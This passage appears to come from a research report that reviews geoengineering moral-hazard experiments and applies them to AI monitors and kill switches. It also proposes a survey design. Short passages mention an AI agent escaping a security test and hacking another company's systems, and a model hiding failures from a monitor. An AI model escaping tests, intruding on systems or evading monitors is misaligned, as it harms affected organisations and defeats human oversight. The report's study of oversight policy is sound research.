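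For AI, the comparison between framings may matter more than the average effect. A company that presents its monitor as the answer to rogue AI comes close to the "major solution" text. A regulator that publishes the monitor's known failures is closer to the balanced account that Antoan and colleagues used. Nobody has tested whether people respond to AI backstops in the same way, but if they do, the company's message is the more worrying one. Adding that alignment matters too may not be enough. *Beyond ‘doing both’* (2026) argues that people who promote carbon removal often say "we need to do both" without explaining what that means or how to achieve it, and that the phrase does little to prevent delay in cutting emissions.

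The other well-known fall in support for climate policy comes from a survey on carbon removal, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air. Kim Wolske and her colleagues surveyed close to 1,000 US adults, according to EPIC, the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago. Those who read about technologies such as direct air capture saw climate change as less of a threat, which weakened their support for climate policy. The link appeared across the political spectrum and was strongest among conservatives. Reading about reforestation did not have this effect, and it raised conservatives' support.

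The effect is indirect, so it is weaker evidence than it may seem. The researchers estimated how much the text lowered perceived threat, then how closely perceived threat was related to support. They randomly assigned who read the text but not how threatened people felt, so the second estimate is only a correlation. In some cases the text also raised support in other ways, which offset part of the loss. A developer or lawmaker responds to the total change in public support, which may be much smaller than the indirect effect.

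The same researchers later found less to worry about. Hart, Campbell-Arvai and colleagues, including Wolske and Raimi, ran two more experiments on carbon removal and varied whether people also read about the impacts of climate change. Most results were null. In one experiment, support for climate policy may have fallen very slightly, but the result depended on whether the analysis controlled for political ideology. Hart concluded in CLOSUP's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy* (2022) that such effects "are likely to be very small" even when they occur.

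Mahajan and colleagues mention another contrary result. In a 2017 experiment by Sütterlin and Siegrist, merely introducing people to solar geoengineering made them less willing to consider other ways of addressing climate change. This is harder to explain if only exaggerated claims do damage.

The evidence on carbon removal may be more relevant to AI than the evidence on solar geoengineering. *Do climate engineering experts display moral-hazard behaviour?* (Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz, 2018) suggests that carbon removal may be more likely to cause moral hazard because people see it as more benign. Spraying sulfuric acid into the sky sounds more alarming than running an air filter, and a software monitor or an off switch probably sounds more like the filter. If so, the solar surveys would understate how much an AI backstop reassures people.

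### Combining the results

No published meta-analysis seems to pool these surveys. The nearest substitute is *In search of weakened resolve* (Austin and Converse, 2021), which reports eight experiments, with 2,514 participants in total, on whether realistic information about climate engineering weakens people's commitment to emission cuts. They provided no compelling evidence of strong or reliable effects. *Geoengineering and Licensing* (Austin, 2020), an earlier thesis on the same question, reports seven experiments that measured how urgent people thought emission cuts were and how motivated they felt to act. Neutral descriptions of geoengineering did not immediately reduce either.

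Eight null results are more convincing than one, but the experiments averaged only about 314 participants, so any one of them could have missed a modest fall. In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) used equivalence tests on a larger sample and found evidence against a meaningfully large effect, including on support for a carbon tax.

Pooling the surveys would also require accounting for differences in what people read. Averaging the effects of Raimi's "major solution" text and Antoan's balanced one wouldn't give the effect of either. The surveys are reasonably consistent if short, balanced descriptions have effects close to zero and enthusiastic ones can lower support, though Sütterlin and Siegrist's result doesn't fit this pattern neatly.

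### Why the effects are mostly small

Antoan and colleagues tested whether news of solar geoengineering works as a danger signal. Their geoengineering message made people agree more (by 0.195 standard deviations) that failing to cut emissions now would probably mean using unproven and harmful technologies later. It also made them less confident (by 0.144) that technology could solve the problem without large emission cuts. Worry about global warming rose by only 0.036, which could be chance.

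So the message made people more pessimistic but hardly changed the policies they supported. The reverse moral hazard in these data is mostly a change in attitudes. Researchers who asked only whether people felt more alarmed after hearing about an AI kill switch could easily mistake that alarm for a change in policy support.

Distrust of the remedy may also keep people from relaxing. Merk and colleagues report that 86 percent of German laypeople, after watching a short video about stratospheric particles, thought the risks were at least somewhat large. This explanation fits the fall that Raimi and colleagues found with their optimistic text. The distrust could fade if the backstop passed a convincing test.

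Cherry and colleagues add a moral version of this explanation. People may think that polluters should make sacrifices, or that natural solutions are better than technical ones, regardless of how likely they are to work. These attitudes might persist even after a successful test. They may have no strong equivalent in AI, where alignment and monitoring are both technical work. However, the public could well think companies ought to fix the systems they sell.

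The text may also be too short to change anyone's mind. Antoan and colleagues found that readers clearly absorbed it: about 70 percent of those who read about stratospheric particles later recognized the idea as one that some experts find promising, compared with about 20 percent of the others. But even the message urging emission cuts did not significantly raise support for them, perhaps because views on climate policy are too settled for a single screen of text to change. It is therefore only mildly reassuring that the geoengineering text did not change those views either.

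A real backstop would bring years of news coverage, advertising and political argument. Some evidence suggests that even the effects of short texts can last. Bolsen, Palm and Luke (2023), in *Public Response to Solar Geoengineering*, surveyed people twice and found that the effects of different framings persisted, though they measured support for geoengineering, not for emission cuts. Opinions about AI policy are probably less settled than opinions about climate policy, so the same amount of text might change them more, in either direction.

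Sample size explains less, because the intervals from the two US surveys allow for a fall of a few points but not a large one, at least for texts like the ones those surveys used. The subgroup results give some evidence that opposite reactions partly cancel out, but they are too imprecise and too inconsistent between surveys to establish it.

### Recent surveys that ask something else

Several recent surveys mention moral hazard without measuring whether the remedy lowers support for prevention. Scott-Buechler (2026), in *Removing carbon, governing deployment*, surveyed 1,488 US adults and included questions about "perceived moral hazard", the effect people expect carbon removal to have on other climate efforts. People can expect carbon removal to weaken other people's efforts without reducing their own. Sloot and Bostrom (2024), in *The role of framing in public support for direct air capture*,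 surveyed 2,891 Americans and found that those who worried more about climate change were both more supportive of direct air capture and more likely to think it would prolong fossil fuel use.

Direct questions are also prone to *acquiescence bias*, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement a survey puts in front of them. Mahajan and colleagues found that it seemed to matter a good deal for attitudes to solar geoengineering and moral hazard. The same bias could distort a poll that asks whether kill switches will make AI companies careless. A randomized comparison mostly removes this problem because both groups have the same tendency to agree.

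Correlations can mislead too. In *Carbon removal support is tempered by concerns over whether biological methods are worth it*, Cox, Waller and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,027 people in the UK and held small group discussions with 60. They found that participants strongly preferred to give carbon removal a substantial role in national climate targets, and traced this to persistent doubt about emission cuts. Their doubt seems to have come before their support for carbon removal. Similarly, if supporters of AI shutdown powers turned out to expect little from alignment research, their low expectations could be the reason for their support rather than a result of it.

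### Lawmakers, experts and companies

A lawmaker can use these surveys to judge whether voters are likely to withdraw support for emission cuts after hearing about solar geoengineering. Most voters probably won't if they hear a balanced description. A legislature that funded geoengineering and then weakened its climate laws could not easily claim to be following public opinion.

But voters rarely get their information from neutral text. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* (2024) describes an experiment with 2,000 American voters that varied both the message and the political party of its source. Support for solar geoengineering depended strongly on whether the source belonged to the respondent's own party, more than on whether the message called the technique a complement to emission cuts, a substitute for them or a moral hazard. The experiment did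 not measure support for emission cuts. Still, it suggests that party leaders could produce a reaction that a neutral survey would not predict, and the same could happen if one party adopted AI shutdown powers as its answer to AI risk.

Lawmakers may also do less about prevention even if public support for it stays the same, because they hear from lobbyists, trade one bill against another, and may treat a new backstop as proof that they have dealt with the problem.

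The closest evidence on insiders comes from Merk and colleagues, who asked 253 climate experts to divide the budget of an imagined global climate strategy up to 2030 among emission cuts, adaptation, carbon removal and solar geoengineering. Experts on solar geoengineering and carbon removal did not give emission cuts a smaller share than other climate researchers did. This is some reassurance that working on a backstop doesn't make people lose interest in prevention. However, the experts chose their own fields, and people who already cared about emission cuts may have been drawn to these ones. About half of the answers also came from researchers at German institutions, which may have made the sample unusually critical of geoengineering. Finally, the experts divided a hypothetical budget, without the real budget and release date that an AI executive has when moving staff from alignment to monitoring.

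Companies can also cut their effort without anyone's opinion changing. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), an economic model, shows how this could happen through prices. In the model, geoengineering lowers the carbon tax, which makes fossil fuels more attractive and clean technology less profitable to invent. Research on both green energy and carbon removal falls when geoengineering is certain to continue. In the baseline case, geoengineering holds down removal research until carbon dioxide reaches 706 parts per million, compared with roughly 430 today.

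A law that excused developers from liability once they installed an approved shutdown switch, like the one in the earlier worked example, could weaken the financial case for alignment research in the same way. An opinion survey of any size would not detect that change.

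## Reading experiments with money and group decisions

People can tell a pollster they support a carbon tax without spending anything, and some may say so to look public-spirited or to please the researcher. Such answers are only loosely related to what people do with money. Among the 2,284 Americans whom Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo tested, the correlation between supporting a carbon tax and donating to a climate charity was 0.23, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was low partly because people could donate to only one of three charities, and a keen supporter of carbon taxes might still prefer to fight poverty. Still, a backstop could change what people pay for without changing the views they state, or the reverse.

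Surveys also question people one at a time, but cutting emissions is a group problem. Each country gains if the others bear the expense, and competing AI developers face a similar problem with safety. Researchers can use games played for real money to test how people behave when their payoff depends on what others do.

### Purchases, donations and clicks

Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2015), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, gave 658 Germans €10 each, which they could keep or spend on €1 carbon offsets, each covering 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Before they chose, one group read a text about climate change, a second read a longer text on the same subject, and a third read about both climate change and spreading particles in the stratosphere. The groups bought an average of 4.00, 4.22 and 4.59 offsets, respectively.

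Chance could explain these differences. The better-known result, that reading about the particles led people to buy about 0.8 more offsets (p = 0.011), appears only after adjusting for opinions such as how well offsets work and whether one has a moral duty to help. Participants gave those opinions after reading the texts, so the adjustment has the same weakness as the one in the 2021 carbon-tax survey. The analysis also leaves out nearly half of the 1,262 people who finished the experiment, mostly because they went too fast to have read the text or answered "don't know" to a key question. In the raw figures, the 95 percent interval for the third group's purchases relative to the first group's runs from about 0.1 fewer offsets to 1.3 more, so a large fall is unlikely and a rise is possible but unproven.

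Merk and colleagues think some people bought offsets to help make the particles unnecessary. If so, the purchases were a gesture, because a few euros of offsets can't affect whether a government sprays the stratosphere. Someone who dislikes the idea of AI kill switches might donate to alignment research as a similar gesture. A company dividing its computing power seems less likely to make one.

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo hid the purpose of their experiment from participants. Each participant read short texts on abortion and gene editing, and a third on either solar geoengineering, ordinary emission cuts or racism. Participants earned up to 30 pence for answering questions about the texts, and could keep the money or donate it to charity. They also saw links to three real petitions. Among those who had read about geoengineering, 15.4 percent donated to the climate charity and 15.3 percent clicked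 on the climate petition. Among those who had read about racism, 14.8 percent donated to the charity and 15.8 percent clicked on the petition.

The equivalence tests ruled out a change of 5 percentage points in donating and of 6 points in clicking. A 5-point fall in donating would be large, though, because it would mean losing a third of the donors. The published estimate and its standard error give a somewhat tighter limit, a fall of about 3 points, or nearly a fifth of donors. That is good evidence against a collapse in giving, but a fall of a tenth remains possible. The outcome that came closest to a significant fall was stated support for a carbon tax (p = 0.083), so there is no sign here that behavior fell more than stated support did.

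Merk and Wagner used a much bigger sample in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*. They paid for Facebook ads by a large US environmental organization and counted how many of about 340,000 users liked its page or signed up for its newsletter. In the first of three experiments, ads that presented solar geoengineering as part of "rational" or "sensible" climate policy attracted about as many likes as similar ads about clean technology.

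The exception was an ad with a "madmen" picture that called solar geoengineering "Big Oil's latest excuse against climate action". Compared with a version that attacked the oil industry without mentioning geoengineering, this ad raised likes by 0.61 percentage points among conservatives interested in the environment and lowered them by 0.74 points among liberals with the same interest. Merk and Wagner attribute the difference mainly to how the two groups reacted to the version without geoengineering.

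"Little effect" is a fair description of the results for likes, but not for newsletter sign-ups, which took more effort. About 2.06 percent of liberals signed up after an ad about cutting emissions, but only 0.89 percent did when the ad also described solar geoengineering and warned them not to let it distract them. Sign-ups fell by more than half, even though both ads asked people to support the same work on emissions. Among moderates, they fell from 1.34 to 0.86 percent. When Merk and Wagner used the same two messages to ask for likes, the one that mentioned geoengineering did slightly better among liberals and clearly better among moderates.

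The length of the ads may explain some of this. The geoengineering ad was longer and used an unfamiliar term, and the study had no comparison ad of equal length on another subject. Facebook's software also influenced which users saw which ad. The newsletter result is therefore weak evidence that geoengineering crowds out support for emission cuts, but it is a reason not to cite the Facebook study as a clear null result.

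These three studies are most relevant to AI where small donors and campaign supporters matter. An organization that raises money for alignment research could run the same kind of test by comparing its appeals with and without a paragraph about kill switches. The studies are a weak guide to how developers would behave, because developers would save far more than 30 pence by doing less alignment work.

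### A game with a shared loss

In a *collective-risk game*, players can each pay to avoid a disaster that would hit all of them. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2023), in *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering*, used this version:

1. Four players start with 200 tokens between them, in the simplest case 50 each. Tokens are worth money at the end.
2. Each player privately decides how many to put into a group account. The player loses those tokens, but each one protects 1 percent of what everybody has left. At 100 tokens the whole group is safe.
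3. If the group falls short, the disaster destroys the unprotected share of everyone's remaining tokens.
4. In some sessions, a group that falls short gets a second chance. Any player can deploy geoengineering for free, and one player is enough to impose it on all four. If it works, everyone keeps all their remaining tokens. If it fails, everyone loses everything.

If all four players give 25 tokens, each ends with 25. If one player gives nothing while the other three give 25 each, that player keeps three-quarters of the starting 50 tokens and ends with 37.5. When everyone reasons this way, each gives 10 and ends with 16. With geoengineering that works 90 percent of the time, the players can give nothing, deploy it, and expect 45 tokens each.

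The players knew the chance of success before they contributed. The predictions below assume that players start with equal sums and care only about their own expected earnings, but the observed averages include rounds with unequal starting sums.

| Chance that geoengineering works | Predicted group contribution | Observed group contribution | Groups that reached 100 | Players who chose to deploy |
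|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not available | 40 | 77.9 | 7.7% | – |
| 10% | 40 | 95.0 | 38.9% | 6.8% |
| 30% | 40 | 92.3 | 33.3% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 0 | 93.2 | 36.1% | 15.3% |
| 90% | 0 | 65.4 | 8.3% | 79.5% |

Unreliable geoengineering made people contribute more. Cherry and colleagues suggest that players feared somebody else would deploy it and ruin everyone. That fear was reasonable, because even with a 10 percent chance of success, 6.8 percent of players in groups that fell short chose to deploy. If four players decide independently at that rate, at least one will deploy about a quarter of the time.

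At 90 percent reliability, contributions were 16 percent lower than without geoengineering. The drop was not statistically significant for groups, but with only 36 group results, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. This result matters most for AI, because a developer that relies on a backstop presumably thinks it is reliable. The evidence that geoengineering doesn't reduce effort is much stronger for remedies that people have reason to fear.

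The players who gave less at 90 percent were also right to, and most should have given even less. They gave about 16 tokens each, which left them with roughly 30 on average if someone then deployed. They could have expected 45 by giving nothing. People in the laboratory responded to a good backstop far less than would be optimal in the economic models. A company that models its costs would probably respond more.

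The penalty for failure makes the game a poor match for AI monitoring. In the game, failed geoengineering destroys even the tokens that contributions had protected. The owner of a monitor that misses a failure is usually no worse off than without one, unless the owner had relied on it. Without the penalty, players would lose much of the fear that led them to contribute more. Emergency government powers are a closer match, because an order to shut down is very costly for a developer. A developer might do more alignment work to avoid such an order, but that is an inference from a game in which the players threatened one another and no government was involved.

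*Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier game in which 120 students played in groups of three, with 100 tokens each per round. Geoengineering was again free, and its effect was certain but could not prevent all the damage. Each player had a different ideal amount of cooling, and too much was as unwelcome as too little. The highest amount anyone chose applied to everyone, so here players had reason to worry about getting more cooling than they wanted.

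In the first five rounds nobody could use geoengineering, and players in both conditions invested about 48 tokens in prevention. In the remaining ten rounds, those with the option invested 41.0 tokens on average and those without it 32.6 (p = 0.029). Cherry and colleagues conclude that the results do not support the moral hazard conjecture. They think players invested more so that the person who wanted the most cooling would have less reason to overdo it. Groups still ended up with about 25 percent more cooling than was best for them.

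Investment fell over time in both halves, as it usually does in such games, so geoengineering slowed a decline. The new rule might have contributed by making players rethink their choices in round six, while players without it continued a game they already knew. Either way, the mechanism needs a backstop that one party can impose on others. One lab's internal monitor doesn't restrict its rivals, so it gives them no similar reason to work harder on alignment.

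### A policymaker who expects people to relax

The people who decide whether to have a backstop are often not the people whose effort it might reduce. In *Climate Games*, Andrews, Delton and Kline (2024) describe a game that separates these roles. Four "citizens" start with 100 tokens each and must raise 160 between them, or everyone loses everything. A fifth player, the "policymaker", has 60 tokens at stake and can't contribute, but can deploy geoengineering at no cost.

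The policymaker knows whether the remedy's chance of success is 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent, but citizens learn only whether the policymaker has deployed it. If the remedy works, it prevents the disaster completely, and if it fails, nothing gets worse. Citizens still have a reason to keep paying, because one who pays a fair share of 40 tokens and helps the group succeed keeps 60. Relying on a remedy with an average success rate of 50 percent leaves a citizen with 100 tokens half the time, or 50 on average.

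Citizens contributed the same amount whether or not the policymaker used geoengineering. In a second experiment, half of them did not see the list of possible success rates, so that they could be as optimistic as they liked. The experiment also added groups that never heard of geoengineering. Contributions stayed near 50 tokens in every condition. They were slightly lower where the instructions mentioned geoengineering, but Andrews and colleagues doubt that the gap means much.

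Policymakers, however, behaved as if they expected citizens to stop paying once they saw geoengineering in use. When it had a 90 percent chance of success, 99 percent of policymakers used it. When the chance was 10 percent, only 39 percent did. Geoengineering was free and harmless, so withholding it makes sense only if the policymaker expects citizens to react this way. Andrews and colleagues call this *moral hazard anticipation*. Some players may instead have thought that a 10 percent chance wasn't worth the trouble, which would produce much the same pattern.

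The original article, *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022), concludes that everyone would have been better off if policymakers had used the remedy. In its simulations, withholding the remedy made groups less likely to avert disaster. At the lowest success rate, 10 percent, the harm must have been modest. Even if the citizens' own efforts had always failed, the 61 percent of policymakers who withheld the remedy would have lowered the average chance of survival across all groups by only about 6 percentage points.

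For AI, this is a reason not to reject a useful monitor merely because people might relax. It applies best to the public, who know about as little as the citizens in the game did. It applies less well to developers. In the game, the policymaker knew how reliable the remedy was and the citizens had to guess, but an AI developer usually knows more about its own monitor than a regulator does. A developer that has measured a catch rate of 90 percent has the same information as the players in the bottom row of the table, where contributions appeared to fall.

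Wil Burns, who taught environmental policy at Northwestern University, objected on a mailing list in 2022 that such studies take place in "an extremely sanitized simulation of the real world". He wondered whether policymakers who favored geoengineering would describe it to the public as neutrally as the experimenters had. The surveys that compared enthusiastic and balanced descriptions suggest his doubt is serious.

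### When outsiders bear the loss

Players in all these games lose their own money if they do too little, whereas AI developers would share the loss with everyone else. To see how much this matters, suppose the four-player game were changed so that outsiders bore part of the damage and each player lost only a share *s* of the tokens that the disaster would otherwise have taken. If there is no geoengineering and nobody else contributes, a player's first token costs 1 − *s*, the part that would have survived the disaster anyway, and saves about 0.5*s* by protecting 1 percent of the player's 50 tokens. Contributing it is worthwhile only if *s* is above two-thirds.

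Self-interested players who bear less than two-thirds of the damage therefore contribute nothing with or without a backstop, so a backstop can't reduce their effort. Developers do spend money on alignment, so they must also have other motives, such as conscience, reputation, law or the wish to sell a product that behaves well. Whether a backstop weakens those motives is a separate question. In the experiments, groups without geoengineering gave nearly twice the predicted amount, but their generosity is only a rough guide to how developers would act, because the players were protecting people in the same position as themselves.

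### Racing for a prize

Holding back tokens doesn't help anyone beat a rival in these games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested a game in which unsafe choices could help a player win. They paired up participants as competing companies and analyzed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The leader at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

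Each unsafe choice increased the risk that the winner would suffer a setback and lose all the points from the race. A winner who had chosen unsafe every time faced a risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game, and one who had done so half the time faced half that risk. This made a small lead very tempting. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always plays safe, one unsafe move turns a shared prize of 50 into a prize of 100, with only a 10 percent risk of a setback even in the most dangerous version.

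People played practically as safely when the maximum risk was 60 percent as when it was 90 percent, although Domingos and Han had predicted safer play at the higher risk. Participants' general taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, didn't predict unsafe choices either.

The version with a maximum risk of 10 percent comes closest to testing a backstop. Lowering the maximum from 90 to 10 percent reduces the danger as much as a backstop that catches eight in nine setbacks. Unsafe choices were more common in this version by about a third of a standard deviation, which looks like risk compensation. (One figure caption gives the opposite direction, but the regressions and the discussion agree on this one.) But the evidence is weak. Domingos and Han added this version months later, after seeing the first results, so they did not randomly assign people between it and the other two. In regressions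 that also accounted for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk, chance could explain the difference.

The opponent's behavior was a better predictor. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high when the opponent had just made one. If companies copy each other like this, a backstop that led one company to speed up could also speed up companies that have no backstop. Copying could also slow companies down. In the race model that UChicago News describes, rivals slow down if one company can credibly commit to more safety.

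The evidence for the result in the title is weaker. In the two most detailed regressions, being behind predicted unsafe play only when both players had just played safe, and this effect was significant in only one of them (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). Domingos and Han state that the findings about opponents and race position came from exploratory analyses and show associations, not proven causes. It would therefore be premature to assume that a backstop is most dangerous when the lab that has it is behind.

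A setback in this race hurt only the player who suffered it. The climate games have a shared disaster but no race, while AI developers face both a race and the risk of a shared disaster. No published experiment seems to combine the two and offer players a backstop. Teesside University, where Han works, describes plans to test sanctions for unsafe development, rewards for safe development and safety agreements. Only modest changes to the existing race game would be needed to add a monitor with a known catch rate and a setback that wipes out both players' earnings.

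## Running a survey experiment on AI backstops

In a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely US voters, 86 percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch and 6 percent disagreed, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The question didn't specify a mechanism, so respondents could have been thinking of anything from cutting the power at a data center to revoking customers' access to a model. It also used an agree-or-disagree format, which tends to inflate agreement.

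We can't tell from this level of support whether an off switch reduces support for other safety measures. In the same poll, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 68 percent supported both the off switch and this restriction. Detecting crowding out requires a randomized comparison like those in the geoengineering surveys.

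One pair of questions in the poll comes closer. When voters had to choose between banning a local data center and allowing one with no AI-specific rules, 57 percent chose the ban, but only 38 percent did when the data center came with guardrails. Safeguards can evidently draw people away from a stricter measure. But many of these voters may have wanted rules all along and picked the ban only because the alternative had none. The guardrails also included job protections such as worker retraining, so the 19-point drop is weak evidence about the effect of shutdown or monitoring in particular.

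Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups whose members supported six policies, including a rule requiring companies to have a kill switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Support for kill switches is therefore a poor measure of how much people worry about those risks.

### The nearest experiments

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have told people about an AI backstop and then measured what they would do about alignment. The closest one concerned the suffering of AI systems. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. Respondents imagined working at a tech company in 2034 and coming to believe that its largest AI model might have subjective experience, meaning an inner point of view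 that can include pleasure and pain.

One randomly chosen group read nothing more. Another read that the company had no safeguards or norms to make "negative or painful subjective experiences" less likely, and a third read that it did have them. All three groups then answered "To what extent would you support or oppose this overall project?" on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

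| Average support | No information | No safeguards | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public | 0.04 | −0.70 | 0.25 |
| AI researchers | 0.52 | −0.60 | 0.54 |

The public's average support was 0.95 points higher, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation, when people read that there were safeguards than when they read that there were none. This effect is far larger than any in the surveys on solar geoengineering. Most of it came from reading that there were no safeguards, which lowered support by 0.74 points compared with no information, while reading that there were some raised it by only 0.21. Among the researchers, reading that there were safeguards made almost no difference compared with no information.

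Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the safeguards group and the group that read nothing more, but this doesn't prove that safeguards fail to reassure. For the public, the 95 percent interval calculated from the published figures runs from a fall of 0.03 points to a rise of 0.45, and the upper end is about a third of a standard deviation.

The safeguards in this experiment made suffering less likely in the first place, so they were closer to primary effort than to a backstop. The outcome measured was support for going ahead with a project, which bears more on risk compensation than on crowding out. The most useful design lesson is that comparing "there is a kill switch" with "there is no kill switch" would probably show a large effect, most of which could be alarm at the missing switch.

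According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about existential risk from AI made people more concerned about catastrophes without making them less concerned about AI's current harms. This result may not carry over to budgets, where spending more on one thing leaves less for others.

*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* is a registered plan for a trial with about 1,500 US adults. The trial randomly varies whether an AI system makes consequential decisions alone or under human oversight, which resembles a backstop. It also includes a donation task with real stakes. Because the trial measures whether people accept handing decisions to AI, it could detect risk compensation but not a cut in alignment work.

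### Four texts

A direct test could begin by giving everyone the same short explanation of alignment. Each person would then read one of four texts, chosen at random:

- The control text describes an unrelated use of AI, such as weather forecasting.
- The danger text describes an AI agent that escaped from a security test and broke into another company's systems.
- The backstop text describes the same escape, then a monitor that lets the developer pause such an agent.
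- The limits text adds test results to the backstop text. The monitor caught seven of ten staged failures, and nobody knows whether it would catch a model that was trying to hide.

Researchers can add neutral detail about how AI agents work to the shorter texts so that all the texts are the same length. Otherwise, readers might respond to differences in length, a problem that Cherry and colleagues acknowledged in their carbon-tax survey.

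The study includes a danger text because any explanation of a backstop has to mention the danger it guards against. With only a control text and a backstop text, the study couldn't separate the alarm of reading about rogue AI from the reassurance of reading about the monitor. With all four texts, comparing the danger group with the control group measures the effect of the alarm, and comparing the backstop group with the danger group measures the effect of the reassurance. Comparing the limits group with the backstop group shows whether being honest about the monitor's weaknesses changes the response.

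The danger text should not mention safeguards. After the result on AI suffering, a line such as "the company had no way to stop it" would probably frighten readers and make the monitor look more reassuring than it is.

A real incident is probably better material than a prediction. In its July 2026 focus groups, Engagious cited warnings from the heads of AI companies, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August it replaced them with the story of OpenAI's agent hacking Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks came to seem plausible. Engagious also changed other parts of the script and did not randomize who heard which version, so this is only weak evidence.

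Researchers who can fund a fifth group should give it an enthusiastic text that presents the monitor as the answer to rogue AI. Overselling produced one of the clearer falls in the geoengineering surveys, and a company might describe its own product that way.

### Outcomes that make people give something up

"Do you support alignment research?" is a weak survey question because respondents give up nothing by agreeing, and nearly everyone supports safety. About eight in ten US adults think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86 percent support for independent safety standards. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 68 percent of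 machine-learning researchers wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority, but they did not have to say what should get a lower one.

High agreement also makes changes in opinion harder to detect. Suppose a backstop lowers everyone's underlying support by 0.1 standard deviations. If half of people agreed before, agreement drops by about 4 points. If 86 percent agreed before, it drops by only about 2.3 points, because most people's support was strong enough that they still agree. Detecting the smaller drop takes about 3,660 people per group, compared with 1,570 if researchers could measure the underlying attitude directly.

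Asking people to choose between proposals reveals more about their preferences than asking them to rate each one. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, had 14,239 people in seven countries compare pairs of proposals for regulating AI. When people rated the proposals one at a time, even the less popular features scored above the middle of the scale. When they had to choose, they picked proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first.

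The main outcome could be how respondents divide $100 million of an AI company's money among alignment research, monitoring and shutdown systems, and new products. Including new products lets researchers see whether respondents move money out of safety altogether. The instructions should also explain that the company has already paid for its existing monitor. Otherwise, people who have just read about monitoring may put money there simply because it is on their minds, which would reduce alignment's share even if the monitor didn't make them feel safer.

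Asking participants whether a company should release a model would measure risk compensation. Every participant would read that a new model disobeyed its instructions in 2 of 100 tests, then choose between releasing it now and delaying. Researchers could also ask for the longest delay, in months, that each participant would accept to fix the problem. This would show small changes that a yes-or-no answer would miss.

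Respondents may overstate their support for alignment work when doing so costs them nothing. To guard against this, the survey could give each respondent a $2 bonus and let them decide how much of it to donate to an alignment charity.

The survey should also measure respondents' beliefs, but only after they make their choices, so that the questions don't influence those choices. The most important question is how many of ten dangerous failures they think a developer would stop in time. Perceived risk is also worth measuring. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), people who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of strong regulation, but the link was no longer significant once the analysis included perceived risk. This is consistent with trust making people feel safer and therefore want fewer rules. A trusted backstop might work the same way, though a correlation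 can't show which of these attitudes came first.

### How many people it takes

Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. If *d* is the effect in standard deviations and the test has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, each group needs

n = 2(1.96 + 0.842)²/d².

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.842 from the power. Detecting an effect of 0.1 takes about 1,570 people. Halving the effect quadruples that to about 6,280.

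Showing that a backstop is harmless takes an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses a bound, the smallest fall or rise that would matter, and the test succeeds if the whole 90 percent interval lies inside it. If the true effect is zero and the bound is *B*, each group needs

n = 2(1.645 + 1.282)²/B².

| Goal | People per group |
|---|---|
| Detect an effect of 0.1 | 1,570 |
| Detect an effect of 0.05 | 6,280 |
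| Show that the effect is within 0.1, if it is really zero | 1,710 |
| Show that the effect is within 0.1, if it is really a fall of 0.03 | 2,520 |
| Show that the effect is within 0.05, if it is really zero | 6,850 |
| Detect a 0.1 difference between the effects on two halves of the sample | 6,280 |

The experiment needs at least 6,840 people, in four groups of 1,710. A backstop probably has some effect, and even a harmless fall of 0.03 raises the required total to about 10,000. As the last row shows, the geoengineering surveys disagreed about which voters react in which way because they were too small to detect these differences.

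Inattentive readers increase the required sample size further. If the text shifts attentive readers' answers by 0.1 standard deviations but only 60 percent of people take it in, the average effect is 0.06, and detecting it takes about 4,360 people per group. Dropping people who fail a quiz about the text could bias the comparison, because different kinds of people may fail depending on which text they read.

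Researchers can reduce the required sample by asking participants about the same outcomes a week or two before the experiment. If the earlier answers have a correlation of 0.5 with the later ones, adjusting for them cuts the sample by a quarter, from 1,710 to about 1,280 per group. This adjustment uses only answers given before anyone reads a text, unlike the adjustments in two of the climate studies.

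The bound is a policy judgment, and researchers should publish it before they collect data. A bound of 0.1 standard deviations corresponds to about 4 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question. If a legislator would drop a shutdown law over a 2-point loss of support for alignment rules, the study needs a tighter bound and several times as many respondents.

### Developers, legislative staff and funders

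Members of the public are the easiest participants to recruit, but they have the least control over alignment budgets. They may also be more cautious than the people who run companies and work in legislatures, who tend to have high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with these characteristics favored safety over innovation less strongly than others did.

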